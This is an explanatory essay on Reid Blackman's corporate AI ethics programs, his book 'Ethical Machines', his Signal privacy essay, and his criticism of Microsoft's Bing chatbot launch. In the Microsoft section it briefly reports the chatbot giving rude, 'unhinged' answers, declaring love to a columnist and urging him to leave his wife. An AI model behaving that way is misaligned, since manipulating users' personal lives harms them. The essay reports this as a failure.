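# Reid Blackman on corporate AI ethics programs, from "Ethical Machines" to "The Ethical Nightmare Challenge"

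## The company ethics program Blackman proposed, 2018 to 2022

Corporate AI ethics is companies' attempt to keep the artificial intelligence they build or buy from wronging people, for instance by rejecting job applicants because of their sex or revealing customers' private information. A company that takes this seriously sets up an AI ethical risk program, which is a standing set of standards, policies, roles, procedures and training. Reid Blackman, a philosopher turned consultant, has advised large companies on such programs since about 2018, but he broke with the approach in 2026.

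Blackman was a professor of philosophy at Colgate University and at the University of North Carolina, Chapel Hill, according to the University of Memphis's *Reid Blackman, Ph.D*. He then founded Virtue, an ethics consultancy. In a 2022 podcast, MOSTLY AI's *AI ethics is science, not just philosophy*, he says he started this work around the end of 2018. In an undated interview, All Tech is Human's *Changemakers*, he says he left academia because social media campaigns were hitting Facebook, Uber and Starbucks, engineers were raising alarms about AI, and he loved philosophy but not the labour of getting it past journal referees. He also became a founding member of the AI advisory board at the accounting firm EY and a senior advisor to the Deloitte AI Institute, according to NACD's *Reid Blackman, PhD*, a profile from an association of company directors. So he has had a commercial stake in companies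 wanting what he recommends, and he is fairly open about it.

The program dealt with machine learning, which Blackman describes as software that learns by example. Given enough photographs labelled with your dog's name, it finds a pattern among the pixels that lets it pick out that dog in a new picture. Companies use the same method to score résumés or loan applications, with past cases as the examples. These systems are narrow AI: each does one job, and people can ask in advance what might go wrong. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and people can use it for many purposes. Most companies became familiar with it only after ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when the main parts of Blackman's program were already complete.

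### The case to executives

Blackman begins with the scale of the harm AI can do, since a prejudiced hiring manager wrongs only the applicants that manager reviews, while a model that has learned the same prejudice applies it to every applicant. He told the business site BRINK in 2022 that AI's ethical and reputational risks grow as fast as its uses. After news coverage, companies may also face regulators and courts. In SAP's *Giving AI a moral compass*, he points to the 2019 investigation of an algorithm from the health company Optum and calls all of these risks "bottom-line concerns."

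Blackman deliberately described ethics in terms of risk. In his experience, executives associate "ethics" with do-gooders or consider it subjective, a view he thinks rests on bad arguments. But they already have risk officers, risk categories and a budget for reducing risk. When All Tech is Human asked him whether ethical risk was the best lens for technology companies, he answered that it was the one "most likely to lead to a sale and thus impact."

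He did not want to drop the word "ethics" altogether, though, and he disliked the popular substitute, "responsible AI." He told MOSTLY AI that under that heading, companies bundle bias and privacy with cybersecurity and the technical soundness of their models. They then grade themselves on the whole bundle, do well on the parts they already understand, and leave the ethical risk unaddressed. His host, Alexandra Ebert, objected that soundness and ethics overlap. She recalled an AI lead at a large company who admitted that its models worked poorly for Black people but was content for them to work for white people, since more data would cost too much. Blackman answered that the models met their specification, but the specification was disgusting. Good engineering would not have fixed this, because somebody had to decide that the product must work for everyone.

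His slogan "AI for not bad," which he puts ahead of "AI for good," reflects the same concern with focus. In Pondering AI's *Practical Ethics with Reid Blackman* (2023), he explains it with a number line: good is above zero, bad is below it, and a company should direct its attention and money to staying out of the negative numbers. He argues that avoiding harm has the stronger moral claim, because helping old people across the street does not make up for hurting others. He also makes an organisational argument, that projects for the good of humanity tend to end up in the corporate social responsibility department, far from the people who design, launch and monitor products.

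Blackman concedes that the business case for an ethics program has limits. He told BRINK that whether a company can ignore the risk unharmed is an empirical question and that some "will get away with it," though he considers it a foolish bet. In BRINK's second instalment, he added that many organisations would do nothing until regulation forced them. He also argued that a program could help a company do more with AI by settling ethical challenges, which, by his account of a *Wall Street Journal* newsletter, IBM's chief executive had named as the biggest obstacle to companies' use of AI.

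### Content before structure

Blackman set out his program for managers in *A Practical Guide to Building Ethical AI*, which *Harvard Business Review* published in October 2020. In a short comment of the same title, the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes summarises the three approaches that Blackman rejects: academic ethics, because it does not address the needs of a business; leaving the matter to practitioners, because they lack expertise in ethics; and high-level principles, because they are too vague. Blackman wants a program that a company tailors to itself, builds into its operations, and can expand and sustain.

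Blackman told MOSTLY AI that leaving ethical decisions to data scientists is both unwise and unfair to them, because they have no training for it. He told Pondering AI that everyone is in favour of fairness, and that the Ku Klux Klan would sign a statement in favour of it. Hundreds of companies can publish nearly identical principles, he argues, because the wording commits none of them to anything. When the principles then fail to guide anyone, managers conclude that ethics is squishy, but Blackman blames the squishy statement they wrote.

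Blackman distinguishes the content of an ethics program, which is the set of ethical risks the company wants to avoid, from its structure, which is how the company finds and reduces them. Structure includes governance, policies, performance measures, procedures, and perhaps a committee. He told BRINK that companies struggle with both, but mainly because they start on structure before they have thought enough about content. A committee that has nothing more definite than "fairness" to apply has very little to guide its decisions.

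The work begins with an ethics statement in which every value must come with guardrails, which are specific commitments that begin "we will always" or "we will never." Blackman's standard example is that because a company values privacy, it will never sell customer data to a third party. That tells employees what the company means by privacy. It also implies a control, since someone has to check that no such sale takes place. He suggests three to five guardrails for each value. A company with five values and five guardrails for each has 25 commitments it can put into operation and check.

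Drafting these guardrails also brings out disagreement. People agree to some immediately, but for others somebody says "maybe, if we were working with this kind of partner." Blackman advises setting the disputed ones aside, finishing the statement, and then bringing senior leaders together to argue through the hard cases and record their decisions and reasons. He calls the result the company's ethical case law. When a new case arrives, the company asks whether it is similar enough to an old one to deserve the same answer.

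Guardrails are an improvement on "we value fairness," but some are firmer than others. Whether a company sold data to a third party is a question of fact. Another of Blackman's examples is never to release a model that nobody has vetted for bias. In the same interview, while discussing regulation, he asks what such vetting consists of, who does it, and what justifies choosing one measure of fairness over another. This kind of guardrail leaves the difficult decisions to whoever does the vetting. Ebert raised a simpler doubt, that she had heard the promise about selling data before and then read reports of what happened. Blackman replied that no statement can make anyone comply. A company that breaks a clear promise has an integrity problem that better drafting won't solve.

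### Fitting the program to the company

Blackman says most companies now want to go straight to implementation, but he tells them to wait because they do not yet know how far they are from their own standards. He has them first do a gap and feasibility analysis, which compares the statement with the policies, people, processes and technology already in place. The company uses it to find out what it could adapt, including whether an existing risk board has room for this work, which roles need training, and whether its current risk categories cover AI or it needs new ones. This is easier for banks, which already review their statistical models for risk, than for a marketing firm, which may have to start doing so. Skipping the analysis is expensive at a large firm because the risk department finds out late that the data scientists have their own scheme, and work stops. Blackman says a start-up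 of 50 people can skip it because it has nothing yet to compare with the statement.

The program also needs a named senior owner who maintains the policies, sets the measures and tracks progress. Blackman told SAP that the chief executive and the board should champion the program, and that the chief data officer or chief analytics officer should own it because that person already oversees machine learning development. Risk management, compliance, cybersecurity and the general counsel's office also take part. This choice of owner has an obvious drawback, which he does not discuss at length, because it puts the program under the executive whose teams build the models. The program therefore depends heavily on the reviewers' independence.

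### The committee

Blackman models ethics review on medicine, which he thinks has done the best job of putting ethics into practice. After the Tuskegee scandal, in which doctors withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis to watch the disease run its course, the United States went beyond general rules and began requiring medical researchers to take each study on human subjects to an institutional review board before starting. He argues that if one industry needs this case-by-case judgment, nobody should expect general rules alone to be enough for AI in every industry.

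He made the proposal in April 2021 in *If Your Company Uses AI, It Needs an Institutional Review Board*. The board he describes, in the summary given by IEEE's *How Institutional Review Boards Can Reduce AI Risks*, has these members:

- engineers and product designers, who can explain the technology and its likely effect on users
- lawyers and security officers
- specialists in ethics
- experts in the field where the company will use the system, such as a doctor for a hospital product
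- at least one person with no tie to the company.

Blackman says teams should bring a project to the board as early as possible, ideally before research or development starts, because changes cost less then. He lets each company decide how much power its board has. A medical board's rejection is final and its changes are compulsory, but a company may prefer to allow appeals. The more authority the board has, the more risk it is likely to remove. The board reasons from precedent. If it refused a contract with one country because of its government's conduct, it applies the same reasoning to similar governments later. Where no precedent exists, it can work through hypothetical cases.

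By the summer of 2022, when *Harvard Business Review* published his *Why You Need an AI Ethics Committee*, Blackman no longer minded what companies called the committee. He also left open how many cases it should decide, telling MOSTLY AI that it might take only the tough ones or all of them. He told Pondering AI that ordinary staff don't need to resolve ethical grey areas themselves, but they do need to notice them and pass them up. With more training, they can later handle more of them on their own. One company he knows of has an "ethical champion" who takes questions to the committee. This arrangement saves time, but the committee won't see a hard case if nobody recognises it as hard.

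Blackman insists on an ethicist, by which he means someone with at least a master's degree in philosophy, and compares the role to a lawyer's. A good lawyer spots legal risks faster than other people do and explains the risks of each choice, and the client then decides. An ethicist does the same for moral risks. Blackman rejects any suggestion that ethicists are priests or oracles, and he admits that his advice sounds self-serving. He also warns that hiring an ethicist and stopping there is "a recipe for disaster," since the person can do nothing without a structure to work in.

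Fortune (2022) named Facebook, Microsoft, Google, Merck and Orange among the firms that had set up boards or committees to oversee AI, and cited a Brookings survey in which about 66% of people thought every company should have one. According to Northeastern University's *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2021), a committee's effectiveness depends on careful design, adequate resources, a clear charge, sufficient power and the right place in the organisation. The comparison with medical review boards is weakest on power, because federal rules back an American medical board, whereas a corporate committee has only the authority the company grants it, which the company can also take away. When Ebert suggested that an outside body might take the most sensitive cases, Blackman called it ideal.

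### Training, pay and purchasing

Blackman wants every employee to be able to recognise an ethical risk, and he wants data scientists and product owners to have fuller training and a handbook. He also wants employees to believe in the program, because those who see it as public relations will do the minimum, and only when they expect someone to check.

Blackman considers employee incentives even more important. He cites Wells Fargo, which rewarded employees for the number of accounts they opened and ended up with phony ones. He told MOSTLY AI that a company should "forget the whole thing" if promotions and bonuses never depend on following its AI ethics policy.

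A program can do all this and still miss the AI that a company buys. Large firms let start-ups take the risks on new products and then buy what works, and a start-up hoping to sell to a big customer has little reason to spend money on ethical checks. The buyers, often in human resources, do not know what to ask. One client came to Blackman with a sensible draft policy that made each model's owner responsible for its risks, even if the model was purchased. But the draft had no process for purchasing officers to recognise machine learning in a product and send it to somebody able to judge it. At a minimum, Blackman would teach buyers to do both. He says he has done no research on how common the problem is.

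Blackman's *Publications*, the list of articles on his website, also includes *Ethics and AI: 3 Conversations Companies Need to Have*, which he wrote with Beena Ammanath in 2022. Both had ties to Deloitte, where he advised the AI institute. In 2020 she co-wrote *Human values in the loop* with Guszcza, Lee and a fourth author for the firm's own review.

### What companies were actually doing

Blackman told MOSTLY AI that once a company understands the sources of risk, the only obstacle to a working program is a lack of corporate will. He is generalising from his clients, who are an unusual group. He told Elliot Leavy in *Can Machines Be Ethical?* that they come to him already worried about their brands, and that he does not try to convince anyone.

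The best independent picture of the period comes from Ohio State University. In *Business Data Ethics*, Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024) report on 23 interviews, averaging 75 minutes each, from September 2017 to March 2019. Fourteen interviewees worked for companies and nine for law firms, think tanks or consultancies that advised them. The team began with its own contacts and asked each person to suggest others. It then surveyed 246 companies and received 51 responses, only 24 of them complete. The firms studied were at the forefront, so the results probably make business as a whole look better than it was. Facebook helped fund the research. The team did not try to judge whether any company's practices worked.

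Within those limits, the study supports much of Blackman's diagnosis. Companies acted mostly for strategic reasons, with reputation prominent among them. More than 75% of respondents in industries that had faced critical media coverage had a policy on these risks, compared with 40% in other industries, though the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. One manager had learned to present ethics questions as product improvement, because engineers who heard "ethics review" assumed they were being accused of something. Published principles played little part in companies' decisions. Only three of the 14 company interviewees mentioned formal principles when they explained how their firms decided. The other 11 described informal tests: does it sound right, is it creepy, would my mother think this is okay? Of the 22 survey respondents who answered a question about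 training, one had a degree in ethics and 12 had law degrees.

Hirsch and colleagues conclude that companies need policies more definite than principles and more consistent than gut feeling, which is close to what guardrails are for. One company already recorded past decisions to use as precedents, much like Blackman's case law. But the interviews ended before his guide appeared, and they cannot show that companies that adopt his program harm fewer people. They also suggest a limit to what written standards can settle. Ohio State University's summary of the project, *CEHV Director Co-Authors Article on Ethical AI and Business Ethics* (2023), reports that ethics professionals often wanted principles that would tell them exactly what to do, and that no such guidelines exist.

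A December 2023 brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) is probably the most relevant evidence on corporate will. Researchers interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners and found that individuals were promoting ethics without institutional support, while product metrics discouraged the work and managers kept reorganising their teams. These findings fit Blackman's emphasis on incentives and senior ownership. They also suggest that a lack of will, even if it is the only obstacle, is a very large one.

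Downes makes the more basic complaint that a company could follow every step of the 2020 guide and end up with a risk-management framework "that has nothing really to do with ethics." He adds that businesses may want exactly that, but then they should not call it ethics.

Blackman could reply that ethical risk, as he uses the term, is first of all the chance that a company wrongs people, and the damage to its reputation comes second. A company cannot write "we will never" without deciding what it owes to others, which is an ethical decision whatever the motive. He deliberately leaves the content of such commitments open because he wants a method that both Hobby Lobby and Patagonia, which he places at opposite ends of American politics, could use. He asks each company to make a serious effort to avoid what "a not unreasonable person" would think wrong, and the ethicist on its committee is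 there to make sure it does.

This seems a good answer for a company that is sincere about ethics. But the procedure doesn't stop a firm from writing guardrails only against the wrongs that would make the news. The Ohio State survey gives some reason to worry about this. In it, 80% of respondents said companies paid a great deal of attention to privacy, while most rated the displacement of workers by automation as essentially irrelevant. When a harm is unlikely ever to embarrass the company, the business case no longer applies, and Blackman has to rely on what he told BRINK as an ethicist, that companies ought to deal with these risks "because people are getting hurt."

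## The 2022 book on ethics, bias, explanations and privacy

That argument works only on people who think ethical claims can be true, and many of the executives Blackman meets doubt it. He answers them early in *Ethical Machines* (2022), a 204-page Harvard Business Review Press book for managers. He then gives a chapter each to bias, explainability and privacy before turning to ethics statements and company programs.

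### Whether ethics is subjective

For years, students told Blackman that there is no truth about right and wrong because people disagree about it. He told MOSTLY AI that this argument assumes there is no fact wherever people disagree, and that the assumption is plainly false. Some people think the Earth is flat, but nobody concludes from this that it has no shape. He gave Pondering AI the example of a jury in which some jurors think the butler did it and others think he didn't. Both sides have decent evidence, but he either did it or he didn't. A juror who weighs the evidence carefully and acquits a guilty butler has reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion. Blackman thinks people deliberating about an ethical question can do the same.

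A common reply is that science can settle the shape of the Earth but can't settle ethics. Blackman responds that science can't verify the rule that people should believe only what science can verify. He answers the complaint that ethics varies from country to country by pointing out that law does too, and companies don't conclude that law is useless.

These replies succeed against the arguments they address. But in the jury example, Blackman assumes that there is a fact about whether the butler is guilty, and subjectivists deny that ethics has such facts, though they accept them about murders. Jurors also know what kind of evidence would settle their case. Two people who agree on every fact about a hiring model may still disagree about whether it is fair, and it is hard to say what further evidence would help. A careful sceptic would add that upbringing and culture explain moral disagreement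 better than hidden moral facts do, and Blackman's examples don't address that argument. He conceded to MOSTLY AI that there might be better reasons than the usual ones for thinking that ethics is subjective.

A company probably doesn't need Blackman to win this debate. His standard, what a not unreasonable person would think wrong, requires only that some moral views have better support than others, and many people who reject objective moral truth would accept that. The practical difficulty is disagreement inside the firm. In a review of the book, Andrei Rogobete notes that some readers may doubt whether asking what is morally wrong will clarify a firm's position when its members disagree about the answer. Like a jury, the committee and senior leaders in Blackman's program have to reach a verdict, which settles what the company does even if it leaves open who was right.

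### Why machine learning makes some risks likely

Blackman separates AI ethics from the rest of ethics because the way a technology works makes certain wrongs more likely, though he sees no difference in principle between the two. Machine learning finds patterns, and some of the patterns in data about people are discriminatory. The patterns can also involve so many variables that nobody can follow them, so a company may be unable to say why its software produced a result. Because models generally improve with more examples, companies have a reason to collect as much information about people as they can. Bias, explainability and privacy therefore come up in every industry that uses machine learning.

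Blackman told BRINK that a fourth group of risks depends on how the AI is used. With a self-driving car, the main danger is killing and maiming pedestrians, which a car could do even if it passed every check for bias, explainability and privacy. With facial recognition, he worries less about the photographs used to train the software than about the surveillance it makes possible. This group is easy to neglect because it is a catch-all, but it includes some of the worst outcomes.

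Blackman doesn't think a company's program needs a category for each of the three main risks. In 2023 he told Pondering AI that he advises against giving explainability its own category, because the company may later want to use the same program for blockchain, a digital ledger that many computers keep jointly. Explainability isn't relevant to blockchain, where the hard question is who governs the ledger.

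### Bias and the choice of a fairness measure

Blackman details the Optum case in *Why You Need an AI Ethics Committee*. Health systems used the company's software to pick out high-risk patients for follow-up care. In 2019 a study in the journal *Science* found that only 18% of the people it picked out were Black, while 82% were white. The researchers calculated that, based on which patients were actually the sickest, the shares should have been about 46% Black and 53% white. Blackman reports their estimate that the software had affected at least 100 million patients.

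The Optum software favored white patients without being programmed to. It used each patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, but the American health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. The selection could therefore be unfair even if the cost predictions were accurate. According to a review by getAbstract, a book-summary service, Blackman traces most discriminatory AI to its training data. He advises companies to check the data for prejudice, collect more from more diverse sources, or reconsider what the system is for. In the Optum case, only the last would have helped much, because more records of the same unequal spending would have led to the same predictions.

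The book's chapter *Bias* opens by asking the reader to judge two defendants. Person 1 and a friend tried to take a child's bike and scooter, worth $80 together, and dropped them when the mother yelled. Person 1 had four juvenile misdemeanour charges. Person 2 stole tools worth $86.35 and had already spent five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. Both are real defendants from a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom. Software that predicts reoffending had rated Person 1, who was Black, a higher risk than Person 2, who was white. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ProPublica found that this widely used software was biased against racial minorities. The vendor replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. They could both be right, because ProPublica had instead compared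 how often the software gave high scores to people who then did not reoffend.

This is why Blackman holds that data scientists can't settle fairness by mathematics, however many measures of it they calculate. An example with invented numbers shows how the measures conflict. A bank has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay a loan, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would. Suppose its model predicts repayment perfectly. The bank then approves 60 people in A and 30 in B, which looks unfair to anyone who thinks both groups should get loans at the same rate. If it instead approved the best 45 applicants in each group, it would still make 90 loans, but it would reject 15 people in A who would have repaid and lend to 15 people in B who would default.

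| | Perfect prediction, A | Perfect prediction, B | Equal approval, A | Equal approval, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 60 | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Good applicants rejected | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Loans that default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Share of good applicants approved | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Share of loans repaid | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Better software won't remove the conflict, since the model in this example already makes no mistakes. In general, let *r* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those applicants whom the bank approves, and *f* the share of applicants who would default whom it approves. The group's approval rate is *rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*. If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups, the approval rates differ by the difference in *r*, here 0.3, multiplied by (*t* − *f*). The rates are then equal only when *t* equals *f*, which means the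 bank is as likely to approve people who will default as people who will repay.

Which policy is fair depends on facts and values that are not in the table. If people in B repay less often because employers and banks have treated them badly for decades, there is a case for spreading loans more evenly, although a default can also ruin the borrower. The 15 good applicants in A also have a complaint, and a lawyer would ask whether the law lets the bank treat the groups differently at all. Blackman told MOSTLY AI that a difference in impact isn't always discriminatory, and that whether it is depends on the industry and the use. He would have a lawyer, an ethicist or a civil rights activist assess a model's rules.

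He seems right that the choice is ethical, but the people who make it need to understand the mathematics. Otherwise they may promise both equal approval rates and equal error rates, which the bank can't deliver together. Careful deliberation also doesn't guarantee a fair result. Ebert, his host at MOSTLY AI, had heard from AI ethicists about organisations that documented all their considerations and still couldn't tell whether their systems discriminated.

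### When a company owes an explanation

An applicant whom the bank turns down will want to know why. Blackman distinguishes two meanings of explainability. A local explanation gives the reason the model produced this applicant's result, while a global explanation gives the rules the model uses to turn anyone's information into a result.

He thinks companies owe people local explanations as a matter of respect. If someone pushes you and then refuses to say why, the refusal adds an insult to the push. Refusing someone a mortgage or a job interview without giving a reason is similar. The case for global explanations is that nobody can judge whether the rules are fair without knowing them. A bank could give every rejected applicant a true reason while applying rules that are unjust to a whole group. Ebert made a related complaint about European data protection law, which lets people learn more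 about their own case but nothing about how the system treats others like them.

Blackman doesn't think every model needs explaining. If software labels pictures of your dog accurately, you may not care how. He told BRINK that diagnosing cancer or deciding on a loan is different because so much is at stake. Explanations take resources and may reduce accuracy. He reports the traditional view that a model simple enough for people to follow will miss some of the complicated patterns that make machine learning useful. Ebert was more hopeful because an explanation for customers has to be simple anyway, however many layers the model has.

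But high stakes are also a reason to want accuracy. When software predicts cancer without giving reasons, a doctor could ignore the prediction or trust the software's track record, and Blackman says it isn't obvious which is right. In The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast's *"Building Ethical Machines" with Reid Blackman, PhD*, a 2023 interview, he warned that an expert who overrules the software may be missing a real pattern. A law professor had told him that software plausibly assesses the risk posed by criminal defendants better than people do, or soon will. But rating defendants is also one of Blackman's examples of a process whose rules people need to see. He gives no general rule for when the most accurate model is one nobody can inspect, and leaves companies to decide use by use. An opaque model seems easier to accept in medicine, where doctor and patient both want the right diagnosis,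 than in court, where a defendant can't contest a rating without knowing the grounds for it.

LIME and SHAP, the best-known technical tools for explaining AI models, estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Blackman objects that they only approximate what the model does and that only data scientists can read their output. Customers, regulators and executives who must approve a launch need different explanations. getAbstract lists truth, ease of use and intelligibility among his criteria for a good explanation. These can conflict, because the fullest account of a complex model is also the hardest to understand. Customers also need a way to act on an explanation. Blackman told MOSTLY AI that he had not yet seen an organisation with a good process for people to report that its AI had gone wrong.

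### Privacy as control

The chapter *Privacy* begins with an imaginary circular office building. Every office has a glass wall facing an opaque central structure, where at least one supervisor watches the workers. The workers can't see who is watching, or whether anyone is. Even if the supervisors kept their notes perfectly secure, the workers would still have reason to complain.

Blackman thinks companies tend to miss that complaint because they equate privacy with cybersecurity, legal compliance or anonymous data. He calls this passive privacy, since people do nothing and rely on the company to protect them. Active privacy is a right that people exercise by deciding who may have their data, for how long and for what purpose. He wants companies to provide both.

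He subtitles the chapter "Ascending the Five Ethical Levels," so he treats privacy as something a company can provide to a greater or lesser degree. getAbstract's review picks out four elements:

- transparency, so that people know a company is collecting their data and who uses it
- control over the data once the company has it
- the ability to opt out, or ideally a rule that the company collects nothing until a person opts in
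- full service for everyone, including people who refuse to share their data.

If a company provides none of these, its customers are much like the workers in the round building. A company that provides all four has to persuade people to share their data, because it can't hide the collection or punish anyone who refuses. Many companies fall in between, such as those that disclose what they collect but make it tedious to object. Full service is likely to be the expensive one for a business that depends on personal data, and Emily Gorcenski, in *Book Report*, finds Blackman too reluctant in his privacy analysis to ask companies to give up money.

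It is even harder for customers to control what a company infers about them. Blackman's favourite example is a phone company that knows where its customers go and also has the addresses of New York's cancer treatment centres. He assumes that holding either set of data alone violates nobody's privacy. But when the company combines them, its software may infer that a customer who visits one of those addresses at 3:30 every Wednesday has cancer. The customer could hardly have foreseen this, and the team that collected the locations may not know what another team later did with them. Blackman proposes making particular people responsible for privacy at each stage of a system's life. That is sensible, but it again leaves the customer with only passive privacy, relying on the company to behave well.

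### The Signal essay

Signal, a messaging app from a nonprofit, avoids that problem by collecting almost no data. Blackman's *The Signal App and the Danger of Privacy at All Costs*, published in the *New York Times* in December 2022, criticized the app. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, as WhatsApp does, so it can't read its users' messages. It also doesn't keep the metadata that WhatsApp does, the records of who is talking to whom, so it has very little to give police who have a warrant.

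Blackman sees this as the moral position that privacy comes before everything else, even when terrorists or child abusers use the app. He considers unwavering support for any single principle dangerous. He also complains that Signal uses "surveillance" for both police monitoring under a warrant and East Germany's random phone taps, which he says makes it impossible to think carefully about either. He argues that since Signal has built its view into the software, people who install it because their friends did are putting into practice the moral views of about 40 staff, who don't answer to the public as an elected government does.

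In his interview with Pondering AI, Blackman called a willingness to sacrifice anything to one value "fanaticism." He imagined a case where you could stop a genocide by peeking through someone's window while they changed. He said that you should peek and that you would owe the person an apology.

Access to Signal would not be limited to one window, though few people would disagree about the window itself. The best reply came from the technologist Tim Bray (2022), who agrees that criminals use the app but argues that nobody can give the police access without destroying privacy for everyone. Somebody would have to decide which police forces qualify, from a county in Minnesota to the Chinese state. Organised criminals and intelligence agencies would try to exploit the same access. Signal's employees would also be able to eavesdrop, so outsiders would have reason to bribe them or threaten their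 families. Joe Pallas, commenting on Bray's post, noted that Signal could guard against a single corrupt employee by splitting the key so that decrypting a message required several people to agree. He accepted that this would make the weakness harder to exploit but would not remove it.

Blackman had rejected this kind of worry in advance. He denied that if anyone has access to data, many unauthorised people will probably get it too, and pointed to nuclear launch codes, which a few people hold without much fear of a leak. The comparison is weak because launch codes sit unused, while a system for intercepting messages would have to handle police requests all the time, and each request could lead to error or abuse.

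Bray also doubts that the police need such a system. The FBI had Signal messages from the Oath Keepers, a militia whose members took part in the January 2021 Capitol riot. Blackman wrote that it was unclear how the bureau got them, but Bray thinks it is obvious that investigators got into the phones or computers that held the conversations. He concedes that strong privacy will sometimes slow the police down.

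Other critics objected to Blackman's faith in good governance. Benz (2023), in *NYT Worries Big Brother Is Not Watching You*, compares metadata to what someone in a parked car could learn by watching your house, such as who visits, when they leave and how often they meet. Her examples of people with good reason to fear such surveillance include a woman who needs an abortion and an undocumented immigrant. The Cato Institute's *Privacy & Its Discontents*, a libertarian reply, cites the American government's record of preying on abolitionists, civil rights leaders and journalists. These replies weaken the charge of fanaticism, because a person can weigh privacy against safety, as Blackman asks, and conclude that governments abuse their access too often for the exchange to be worth it.

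Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wrote that the essay creates the appearance of a debate about more or less settled issues, in a response quoted in Pixel Envy's *Unsettled Questions About Privacy and Law Enforcement*. Pixel Envy comments that the issues are still controversial, even if the law may be largely settled. Whittaker had explained the reasoning behind Signal in an interview conducted before the essay came out but published afterward, in The Markup's *Back into the Trenches of the Crypto Wars* (2023). She said that nobody expects a pen manufacturer to tell the police everything a customer has written with one of its pens, and that Signal works the same way.

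Blackman's point about accountability holds up better than the rest of his argument. Signal's staff did decide, without a public vote, that a warrant served on the company would not produce its users' messages. Bray may be right about security, but that doesn't settle who should make such decisions. Blackman's dismissal of the app as "government-evading technology" has become harder to defend, though. According to Reason (2025), CIA director John Ratcliffe testified that most of the agency's officers have Signal on their computers. He added that the federal cybersecurity agency recommends encrypted apps like Signal to senior officials whom foreign adversaries might target.

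## Generative AI, Microsoft and the case for regulation, from 2023

Two months after his Signal essay, Blackman argued in the *New York Times* that Microsoft had good principles but had broken most of them. In February 2023 the company had launched a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Blackman already expected many companies to wait for regulation, and he now argued that even one with a serious ethics program would not regulate itself when enough money was at stake.

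### Microsoft's principles and its chatbot

Microsoft had already done much of what Blackman recommends. Microsoft's *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) describes how the company set up a committee of researchers, engineers and policy experts in 2017 and adopted its AI principles in 2018. It opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, wrote an internal standard that turned the principles into guidance for engineers, and strengthened that standard in 2022. That summer a Microsoft team examined OpenAI's latest technology without added safeguards and found that it could repeat stereotypes and make up convincing falsehoods. The company then worked on ways to measure and reduce both.

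Microsoft's *Putting principles into practice* lists six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. In a March 2023 interview with CNN's Wolf (2023), Blackman said that Microsoft had historically been one of the biggest supporters of AI ethics, but that it had launched its chatbot "way too quickly" and flouted five of the six. He thought the motive was market share, since Microsoft had tried for years to catch up with Google in search.

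In the chatbot's first weeks, users were calling its answers "unhinged" and "rude," according to Fortune (2023). Its replies to the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose included a declaration of love and advice to leave his wife.

In April Microsoft (2023) maintained that it had developed the new Bing in line with its principles and its standard. Both accounts could be true, because executives can launch a product too early even when staff have followed every step of a procedure. Microsoft knew from its own work in 2022 that the technology made things up, so its program did find at least one of the main risks. It seems to have lacked someone with both the authority and the will to delay a launch that executives badly wanted. Blackman didn't tell Wolf which five principles he had in mind. His charge is easy to accept for reliability but harder to assess for privacy or accountability.

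In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its central ethics and society team. Meyer (2023) recounts in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that a former employee said the team had helped product groups understand how to apply the company's principles. Microsoft replied that over six years it had added people to the product groups to do this work, and had also expanded its Office of Responsible AI. According to Digital Trends, some team members moved elsewhere in the company and seven lost their jobs, in a year when Microsoft cut 10,000 jobs.

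Seven jobs are weak evidence that a company that size has given up on ethics. Platformer also reviewed a recording from late 2022 that supports Blackman better. In it, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were applying "very, very high" pressure to get the newest models to customers fast. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, told Meyer she believed Microsoft had wanted to be on the right side this time, but she thought its ethics work was probably not stable in the long term without a central team.

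Blackman drew a general conclusion from this one case. Microsoft is a reasonable company to generalise from, because firms with weaker programs will presumably do worse under the same pressure. He also told Wolf about Amazon, which did hold back. Amazon built software to sort job applications and trained it on ten years of résumés that people had judged worth an interview. The software learned to mark down women. Amazon spent two years trying to remove the bias, failed, and threw the software away, which Blackman calls a success story "in some sense." But the comparison with Microsoft is limited, because Amazon gave up an internal tool and Microsoft would have had to pass up a chance at Google's market.

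Blackman told Pondering AI that self-regulation will work in some cases. In many others, he said, companies will release a product before checking it because they want to announce first, and one company's restraint doesn't restrain its competitors. A commentary in Fortune (2023) made a similar complaint about OpenAI, which had declined to release an earlier version of GPT because of possible misuse but deployed ChatGPT once it could make money from it.

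Microsoft, which Blackman criticised for failing to regulate itself, agreed with part of this. It wrote in *Meeting the AI moment* that not all organisations would adopt responsible practices voluntarily, and it asked for laws centred on the highest-risk uses. Fortune (2023) reported that by May the company was calling for a new government agency and for licences covering the most capable models and the data centres that train and run them. Such licences would be easier for Microsoft to obtain than for a start-up.

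### What the law should forbid

Blackman wants the law to deal with the most serious harms first. He told Pondering AI that a government must at least protect people from whatever blocks their access to the basic goods of a decent life, and that hurt feelings don't qualify. His examples in the CNN interview include discrimination at scale against women or people of colour, self-driving cars that kill pedestrians, and Facebook showing ads for houses for sale to white people and ads for houses for rent to Black people. He wants the penalties to be more than token. He doesn't want to stop companies from developing AI, partly because he thinks the United States has to compete with China.

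Above that minimum, he wants companies to act on their own values, as long as those are reasonable, so that Hobby Lobby and Patagonia can each keep theirs. Hobby Lobby is a difficult example. In 2014 the craft chain, whose owners are conservative Christians, won a Supreme Court case that let it leave certain contraceptives out of its employees' health insurance. The owners thought they were living by their values, while critics thought they were imposing them on their staff. Legislators who want to leave room for company values still have to decide whose interests a company may override.

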